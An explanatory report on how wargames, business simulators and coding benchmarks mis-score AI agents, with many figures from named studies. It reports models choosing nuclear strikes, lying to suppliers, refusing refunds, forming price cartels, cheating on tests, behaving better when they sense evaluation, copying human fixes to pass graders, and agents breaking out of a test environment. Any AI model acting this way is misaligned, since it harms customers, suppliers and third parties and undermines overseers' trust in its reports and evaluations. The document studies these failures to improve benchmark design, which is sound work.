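GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline, counting games against itself. In a 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

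The deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. They included the first-strike crisis and one in which defeat meant the execution of the leadership. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated even in the first-strike scenario. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

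Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect in a much simpler game. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. Attacking a passive opponent was the best outcome, mutual peace came second, mutual attack third, and being attacked while passive last. Games lasted at most ten periods, but only some of the players knew this.

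| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who could send messages, unknown length | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players told there were exactly ten periods | 100% |

There were 80 games of each kind, spread over four models. Knowing the length affected only what the players could infer. In the tenth period an attack can't provoke retaliation later, so both sides should attack. But then keeping the peace in the ninth period can't secure peace in the tenth, so both should attack in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The models' written reasoning often followed this argument, and war broke out after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods. A known ending can therefore be enough to cause war, at least when the payoffs make attacking the standard game-theoretic solution.

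### The same model under other rules

Researchers worried about escalation before Payne's tournament. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. A separate language model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

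In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a two-move crisis game between the United States and China. The models and experts behaved similarly on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the differences depended on the model and its instructions. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they simulated a discussion among the players before stating the team's actions. The game had no nuclear options, so it provides no human benchmark for Payne's results.

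The problem persists in later models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which some of twelve models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that framing a scenario about Greenland around coercion raised the escalation rate of eight models from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent.

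The clearest contrast with Payne is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test with no score. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend one of five responses to each of 76 crises. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Adding sentences that described a threat to the nation's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the combined rate of nuclear use and threats by 8 percentage points for one model and by 4 for each of two others, with no significant effect on the rest.

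Part of the contrast between 2 per cent and 95 per cent is a matter of counting. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ = 0.47

So even models that rarely recommend using nuclear weapons in a single answer could still use them in nearly half of such games. Something else must explain the rest of the gap.

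At the other extreme, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made a nuclear launch the winning move. The model advised a nation in the last round of what the prompt called an academic game. A launch would destroy the opponent, which had no nuclear weapons, and win the game immediately. The prompt didn't mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win. Touchent varied whether the nation needed to launch.

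| Model, prompted in English | Launches when losing | Launches when level | Launches when already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Test | What the rules rewarded | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
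|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Territory, with more turns to come | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Territory at a fixed time | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Launching, which won immediately | 90 of 90 runs in English |

The tests differ in many other ways, and Payne's counts include threats valued at 450 or more. Still, nobody could predict the other rows from any one of them, so a single "rate of nuclear use" for GPT-5.2 would mean very little.

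### Nuclear use by human players

The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of American political-military games from the Cold War. As Burns and colleagues report, senior policymakers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when doing so would have helped them or when the control team asked outright whether they would. Other players laughed at or ignored some of those who suggested a nuclear strike. The players' reasons for reluctance mostly concerned deterrence, practicality and reputation, though Pauly also mentioned ethics. The Red team whose contingency plan became a nuclear strike was one of the few exceptions.

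These games differed from Payne's in several ways that could explain the contrast. In the basic design, teams submitted plans and a control team updated the story, and the more violent side didn't automatically gain territory. The players also had careers and colleagues, which a language model doesn't. One participant at Pauly's talk thought the players didn't want their peers to see them as warmongers after the game.

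Human players have also escalated simulated crises to a nuclear exchange, as in Proud Prophet, an American game played in 1983. The game's last message was "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked its participants and helped weaken the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

Organisers can make such consequences harder to ignore by continuing the game after the nuclear exchange. The next move might begin with casualty reports, refugees and a damaged government that the same players still have to run. Human players may remember this aftermath in their next game. A language model normally starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, so describing the damage after its final choice won't affect how it plays. The organisers would have to tell it beforehand that play will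 continue, or show it the damage while it still has decisions to make.

### Telling a model that the crisis is real

Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. They answered when the question was posed as a move in a game. The game framing makes the experiment possible, but it may also produce more launches than a sincere request for advice would.

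Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and lowered it for all 20 models. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included. The experiment shows that models respond to signs of a test, but not how they would respond to a real war.

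A more direct approach is to tell models that the events are real. *VirtualCrime* (2026) questioned eight models about simulated crimes and sometimes told them that a user was carrying out the plans in reality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate rose from 4.5 to 73 per cent under the strongest version of this message, which also included a claim about responsibility. Claude Haiku 4.5 already refused in most runs, and the other six models never refused.

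Whether a model called the claim credible did not reliably predict its behaviour. The two Claude models almost never called it credible, yet it made them refuse more often. DeepSeek-R1 called the strongest version credible in about 95 per cent of runs but never refused. In a nuclear experiment that labelled some crises as real, the experimenters likewise couldn't assume that the label had worked.

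Adding realistic detail also changes the task. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) turned abstract gambles into practical decisions, such as whether to plant an experimental drought-resistant crop. It notes that such details matter because a sensible adviser may accept more risk in some domains than in others. If a model behaves more cautiously in a detailed crisis, the details may have given it better reasons for caution without making the crisis seem any more real.

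### Four explanations for the escalation

Payne's results fit at least four explanations. An experiment could test each by changing only one feature of the game.

| Explanation | Change to make |
|---|---|
| Nobody dies and the game ends | Announce ten more turns after any nuclear strike, during which each side must cope with the damage |
| The scoring rewards dominance | Stop nuclear actions from gaining territory |
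| The training text is full of escalation | Replace the nuclear vocabulary with neutral terms, but keep the rules and the number of deaths |
| The model's judgement is poor | Use a version in which escalation usually loses, and give some players an accurate forecast of each action's results |

In each case, a clear fall in nuclear use would support the explanation. The first experiment also needs a version with ten extra turns but no damage. Without it, a fall might only reflect the longer game, since Chupilkin showed that the game's expected length matters. The last experiment compares players who have the forecast with players who don't.

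The scoring explanation has the strongest support so far. GPT-5.2 hardly ever recommended nuclear use when there was nothing to win and always launched when launching won the game. But scoring alone doesn't explain why, in Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched every time it was already winning and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Both models had the same instructions and victory was certain for both, so differences between the models must also matter.

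Training text may partly explain why the models launch nuclear weapons. Payne notes that they were probably trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Touchent found better evidence by changing the language in which the models reasoned. Given an English prompt and already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs, which the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries memories of their victims. However, five of the nine models launched at high rates in every language. Adding the instruction to reason in English also raised Sonnet's rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so some of these effects have little to do with Japanese.

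Inconsistent answers are part of the evidence of poor judgement. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times. On 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. The models had no score to pursue and the facts were identical each time, so neither the rules nor the consequences can explain the difference. These systems have some randomness built in, but an adviser whose answer on nuclear threats depends on chance is not exercising good judgement.

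Having people play Payne's game under his rules would help test all four explanations. If experienced officials also used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the rules would be the most likely cause. If they held back, as they did in the Cold War games, the models' dispositions would explain more of the nuclear use. Games with human players would also be a better comparison than the historical one Payne uses when he calls the models' rate of nuclear use remarkably high, because real leaders never faced a contest that ended in victory at 5 points.

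### Language models as umpires

Rivera and colleagues used a language model to describe the consequences of each move, so the model influenced how serious those consequences appeared. How reliable such descriptions are depends partly on how much freedom the model has in writing them.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested this on 378 player actions from nine games about an AI security incident. For each action, the player states the odds that it will succeed, the umpire sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only how the umpire set the target. In the rigid version, the target came from the rulebook. In the semi-rigid version, a language model could adjust the rulebook's number, and in the free version, the model chose the number. Epstein then ran the same model again on the same actions.

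| Method | Outcomes that changed when the same model ruled again |
|---|---|
| Semi-rigid | 3–6% |
| Free | 14–16% |

An outcome changes only if the die roll falls between the old target and the new one. Each step on the die accounts for one roll in 20, so a 15 per cent rate of change means that a free umpire's two targets differed by about three steps on average. The choice of method seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. Replacing one company's model with another's added only about 3 percentage points, a difference that nine games are too few to confirm.

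The overall success rate can hide these changes. A panel of four language models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. Overall, the panel was about as strict as the rulebook. Individual reversals can still matter a lot. One of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time a model ruled again.

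Consistent rulings can still be wrong, and Epstein didn't measure which ones were right. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that a specialised military model agreed closely with three human umpires on 500 rulings from historical wargames. But if all three umpires would let a brigade cross a river without bridging equipment, a model that agrees with them would allow it too. A direct test of leniency would mix impossible moves into the game and count how many the umpire allows.

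Making a model follow the rulebook also doesn't prevent exploits. Epstein's players followed a script and had no reason to exaggerate their odds. If the rules require the umpire to accept a player's stated odds, a player trying to win could claim a 95 per cent chance of success for every action, and an umpire that applied the rules consistently would give it an easy target every time.

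## Simulated shops and service desks without real customers

Some companies already let language models order stock, set prices and answer customers, and developers test models on simulated versions of these jobs. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Several high-scoring models have lied to suppliers, refused refunds or fixed prices with rivals. A real business that did these things could lose customers and face fines, but the simulator imposes little or no penalty.

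### How Vending-Bench works

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model $500 and charged it $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The model looked up products, emailed wholesalers, set prices and sent a second agent to fill the machine. The wholesalers were real companies, but GPT-4o wrote their replies, using information about what they sold.

Nobody bought the drinks either. A formula calculated each day's sales from three numbers that GPT-4o had chosen for each product: a reference price, base sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, the price is 20 per cent above the reference, so sales fall by 30 per cent:

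10 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.20) = 7 cans

The simulator then adjusted for the weekday, the month, the weather and the choice of products, and added random noise. The formula had no term for how the shop had treated its customers the week before.

Early models struggled, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best average. It averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in one run it misjudged when its orders would arrive, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI because the $2 fee kept coming out of its account.

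The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers now overcharge or cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. Under the instructions, only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts. Unsold stock is worthless on the last day, so a sensible agent lets its stock run down before then. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

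Other researchers have built simulated supermarkets and online shops. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five of them and notes that such tests judge an agent mainly by the money it accumulates, so they could have the same weakness.

### Scores and conduct

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares five recent models. The balances come from games each model played alone.

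| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing about 30 times |

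Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

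Press accounts sometimes confuse the solo and Arena games. Andon Labs lists the $11,182 as a solo score, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* presents it as the result of competitive play in which Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals. The solo game has no rivals, so cartels can't explain that score, though lies to suppliers might.

Misconduct is not necessary for a high score, since the top model never lied. Andon Labs attributes good results mainly to steady work throughout the year and to low purchase prices, obtained by bargaining or finding better suppliers. Refusing refunds seems to matter less. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, quotes a note in which Claude Opus 4.6 praised its own "refund avoidance" for saving hundreds of dollars over the year. A saving of $500 would be only 6 per cent of the model's average final balance of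 about $8,018. Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received, while GPT-5.5 paid every one it received and still made more money when the two competed in the Arena.

A low score also doesn't show how much money an agent lost by being honest. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 had largely stopped deceiving people and earned much less than Opus 4.7. But it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its vending machine mostly empty.

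### Putting the consequences back

A model that refuses a $5 refund in the simulator keeps $5. Now suppose that one refusal in ten drives away a customer who would have brought in another $80 of profit:

5 − 0.10 × 80 = −3

Each refusal now loses $3 on average. Refusing 200 requests would gain $1,000 in the simulator but lose $600 when customers who leave are counted. Refusing is no longer the best strategy once the chance of losing the customer exceeds 5/80, or about 6 per cent.

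| Chance that a refusal loses the customer | Average gain from refusing |
|---|---|
| 0% | $5 |
| 5% | $1 |
| 10% | −$3 |
| 20% | −$11 |

A real vending machine on a street might be near the top of this table, because many of its buyers are passers-by who would never return anyway. For these buyers, a disputed card payment may be the more important consequence missing from the simulation. If the bank returns the $5 and charges the shop a $15 fee, refusing refunds stops being profitable once a quarter of the refused customers complain to their bank.

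Lying to suppliers goes unpunished in the simulation because nobody checks the agent's claims. The false soda price saved Opus 5.5 $0.35 a can, or $105 a month if it bought 300 cans a month. If suppliers asked to see an invoice, the lie would gain nothing, and if they stopped trading with liars, it would lose the agent money. The best strategy would then be to collect real quotes, which takes only a few more emails. The simulated supplier believed an unsupported claim, which is a case of lenient adjudication. But real suppliers also fall for bluffs, so the honest strategy's advantage might be small.

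Keeping goods that a supplier forgot to charge for also works only if nobody checks. If the supplier later found the error and sent a bill, the model would only have delayed payment, and it might lose a good supplier.

Price-fixing in a simulated shop carries no legal liability. Futurism describes how Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and then boasted that its "pricing coordination worked". Suppose instead that each member of a cartel earned an extra $2,000 but faced a $50,000 penalty if caught. Joining would pay only if the chance of being caught were below 4 per cent.

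Models seem to respond to such calculations. The Arena has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and Andon Labs quotes Opus 4.8 considering whether a rival might use it. The model decided that price coordination wasn't against the rules, agreed to the cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. When it turned down other unethical offers, it seemed to be avoiding punishment rather than acting on ethical grounds.

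This makes the repair less simple than adding engine wear to a convoy simulator. Realistic penalties would make the score a better guide to how much a model could earn in a real business. But a model might then behave well only because it expected to be caught, and the test would no longer show how it acts when it doesn't expect that. Developers who want to measure both earning potential and behavior without the threat of being caught need to run the simulator with and without the penalties.

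### Failures that appeared only in a real shop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to run a real shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025. Employees could message the model to request products or complain, and people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge.

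This shopkeeper was far too lenient with its customers, unlike the simulated ones, which had been hard on theirs. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

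It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. The emails about the FBI show that this sort of breakdown also happened outside the real shop.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), about the second phase, describes a more successful business. Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 ran it with better tools, a checklist for pricing new products and another AI agent as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. New failures appeared as well:

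- The shopkeeper and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which an American law of 1958 forbids.
- After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.
- During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how a whole group had voted, and announced that another employee was now in charge.

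A vending-machine simulator is unlikely to produce any of these tricks, because its customers only buy, stay away or ask for a refund. The designers would have to think of inventing a contract or rigging an election before they could build a customer to try it.

Differences between the models may explain some of the contrast between harsh and soft shopkeepers, since the misconduct in the simulator comes mostly from models newer than those in Project Vend. Sonnet 4.5 was not ruthless in the simulator either. It declined to collude and wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems in Project Vend.

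The real shop was also an unrepresentative test, because most of its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed seeing what they could get away with, which few people try at an ordinary vending machine. Such customers are useful for finding weaknesses, but their purchases are a poor guide to normal profits. Anthropic later lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

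Vending-Bench also leaves out the problem of finding customers. Its formula gives every product some base sales, so a model that stocks popular drinks at sensible prices will sell them. A high score is therefore little evidence that the model could find customers for a real business, which has no guaranteed sales. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from three companies think up businesses and run them on the open internet. The 15 businesses on its opening page had made 12 sales between them, and all were losing money, though they may have been only days or weeks old, so it is too early to call them failures.

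Andon Labs is also trying to combine the two kinds of test. It copies a real deployment into a "digital clone", where it can repeat the same situation many times, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The clone starts with a real history of messages and orders, but a simulator still has to decide what the customers do from then on.

### An airline desk with written rules

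Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the company Sierra introduced tau-bench in 2024 to test AI agents on customer service. One language model plays an airline's agent, and another plays a passenger, following private instructions about who the passenger is and what they want. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing bookings. After the conversation, the grader compares the booking database with the state it should be in if the agent followed the policy.

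The software generally doesn't enforce the policy, so an agent can make a forbidden change, but the grader will usually catch it because the database will be wrong. Rudeness doesn't affect the database, so an agent that curtly refuses a grieving passenger can score as well as one that kindly explains the rule, although a real airline might permanently lose a customer it treated curtly.

The policy itself has a loophole. It forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, but it lets passengers with any ticket move to a better cabin if they pay the difference, and it allows flight changes on the better tickets. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a case from an updated version of the benchmark in which a distressed passenger with a basic economy ticket wanted to change flights. The expected answer was to refuse. Opus 4.5 instead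 proposed upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. The policy allowed both steps, but the grader marked the result as a failure because the booking no longer matched the expected one.

The policy's wording supports Anthropic's presentation of the failed task as a clever solution, though the company has an obvious interest in presenting it that way. The passenger gets the new flight and the airline gets the price of an upgrade. In the equation *S* = *V* + *E*, the strategy has a high real value (*V*) and a large negative error (*E*). Developers who selected models by this score would favour one that never found the solution.

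Anthropic acknowledged that finding a way around an intended restriction could count as reward hacking in other settings. A similar trick shows why, because the policy also lets passengers cancel a business-class ticket at any time. A passenger with a $150 basic economy ticket that they can't cancel could pay $350 to upgrade to business class, cancel, and receive a $500 refund. The airline would lose the $150 that its restriction was meant to protect.

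The helpful upgrade and the costly refund both follow the written rules, so someone who knows what the airline wants has to decide which is acceptable. The designers can then either close the gap in the policy or have the grader accept more than one final booking. Marking every unexpected solution as wrong avoids that decision, but it treats the upgrade and the refund as equally bad.

### Models that recognise the test

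Recognising a simulation can make a model behave worse. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model decides which misconduct to avoid based on how easily someone could detect it, not how much harm it would do.

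Recognizing the benchmark can also hurt a model's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the original Vending-Bench paper, including the three numbers behind the demand formula. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. But they may not be the main reason for its low rank, because its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had averaged only $5,422.

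In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that models can often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The same year, Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test.

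Anthropic's own figures suggest that its models now recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema points out that the report contains almost nothing on whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

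A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Some runs included an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the work tentative. It also tests what happens when a model is told about a test, which may differ from what happens when it works this out for itself. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and fits the earlier finding that language models became less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned an alignment test.

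These results are easier to reconcile with Fable 5's skipped payment if we consider what the model expects the evaluators to score. A model has a reason to behave well if it believes they are checking its honesty, but less reason to pay a refund if it believes they are counting only its money and that its customers are imaginary. We miss this difference if we ask only whether a model knows it is in a test.

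A low rate of cheating on planted opportunities may therefore overstate how honest a model is elsewhere. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across peralice's benchmark, against roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task with unplanted flaws, it exploited them by moving work outside the part of the program that the grader timed.

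## Coding benchmarks whose graders accept false solutions

A coding benchmark gives an AI agent a program with a fault to fix or a feature to add, then runs tests to determine whether the agent succeeded. The tests apply the same rules to every agent, but they cover only what the test writers thought to check, so a program that doesn't work may still pass. The effect is the same as when a wargame umpire lets an invalid move stand, except that nobody decided to be lenient.

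The best-known benchmarks of this kind belong to the SWE-bench family. Their tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. The agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before anyone fixed it. It submits a set of changes, called a patch, and the grader runs the tests that came with the human fix.

### How false passes can change a ranking

Suppose an agent truly solves a share *p* of the tasks, and the grader accepts a share *f* of its failures. The reported score is:

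score = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

| Model | True success *p* | Failures accepted *f* | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Weaker | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The weaker model ranks first, and would for any *f* above about 0.10. If the grader accepted the same share of both models' failures, the stronger model would stay ahead, but by a smaller margin.

Both models face the same grader, but *f* can differ because it depends on what each model does when stuck. One might submit its best attempt, which usually fails, while the other searches the computer for the answer. A false pass can also happen without an exploit. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that passed a research task by stating an artwork's place in a list, though the agent had never managed to load the list. They counted this pass as unearned but not as reward hacking.

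### Repositories that contained the fix

SWE-bench tasks include the project's version history, which records every change to the code. In some tasks this history included the human fix made after the bug report, so an agent could display the answer with an ordinary command. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, says in its *Background* to a 2025 review of cheating that users of the benchmark noticed agents doing this.

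The fault reappeared in later benchmarks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, with and without the later history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the clean-up code had worked only for Python projects.

| Benchmark | Model | Fall in score after the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
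| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 points |

Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45 to 50.58 per cent. If the lower figure is its true success rate, the original grader had accepted about 14 per cent of its failures:

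*f* = (0.5745 − 0.5058) / (1 − 0.5058) = 0.14

Agents that looked up the fix did not always need it. GPT-5.4 opened the human fix in slightly more tasks than Opus 4.6 (5.3 against 4.7 per cent), but its score fell only half as much, probably because it could have solved more of those tasks without the fix.

After the history was deleted, agents could still find the answer on the internet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the human solution word for word from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. Copying therefore accounted for at most 114 passes, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

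Dan and colleagues cut off the internet while agents worked. A few agents, unable to download a software component, built a fake one that satisfied the tests on the agent's own computer. The researchers now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the task and run the tests there, where those fakes fail. A fake inside the patch would still pass, so they also inspect the patches.

Blocking the internet can also stop agents from working as a programmer normally would. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents most often used the internet to install software, and some also consulted documentation. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline but allow approved websites in its cybersecurity tests. Isolation can also fail. Axios' *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* reports that in 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment of a safety test and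 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Tests that check too little or too much

One SWE-Bench Pro task required a cache, which stores results so that a program doesn't have to fetch them again. According to Dan and colleagues, the tests covered only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

*SWE-Bench+* (2024) looked for such cases in the patches of an early agent based on GPT-4. The agent had passed 22.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had already screened for unfair tests. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

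| Finding | Patches that passed |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 14 |
| Incomplete | 11 |
| The fault report or its discussion gave away the solution | 37 |
| No problem found | 50 |

Counting only the last group cuts the score to 10 per cent. The 25 wrong or incomplete patches alone imply an *f* of about 0.06, since the agent truly failed 413 tasks. Weak tests also made 24 per cent of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect, according to research cited in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

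An umpire can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4 per cent of these, the tests rejected working solutions. That amounts to 16 per cent of the whole benchmark:

0.276 × 0.594 = 0.16

If those tests rejected every working solution that differed from the human one, an agent that solved every task in its own way would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

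OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI tools picked out suspicious tasks and five engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4 per cent of tasks was that the tests checked too little. The AI reviewers put the figure at 4.1 per cent, so an audit by AI alone might have missed many of these tasks.

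Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89:

| Effect of the fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| A correct solution could fail | 357 | 46 |
| The task was too easy, or a bad solution could pass | 19 | 37 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most of the faults therefore made the grader too strict. Engineers could often fix these by adding a missing requirement to the instructions or by correcting the scripts that ran the tests. Tests that checked too little were harder to deal with. The engineers did not write new ones, so they discarded nearly every task with such tests.

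Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks flagged by the main audits, or about two hours per task. Before accepting a corrected instruction, they gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human solution, and checked that this person's program passed. The corrections raised scores. Dan and colleagues report that all the leading agents now solve 15 of 18 tasks that every agent had previously failed. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent of the repaired benchmark. The best models' scores now differ too little to show much about their abilities.

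### An agent that did nothing

The airline tasks in tau-bench, the customer-service test, include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In these tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged booking database. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that gave only empty replies. It passed all of these tasks, which make up 38 per cent of the airline set, and beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35 per cent. The empty agent had a *p* of 0 and an *f* of 0.38.

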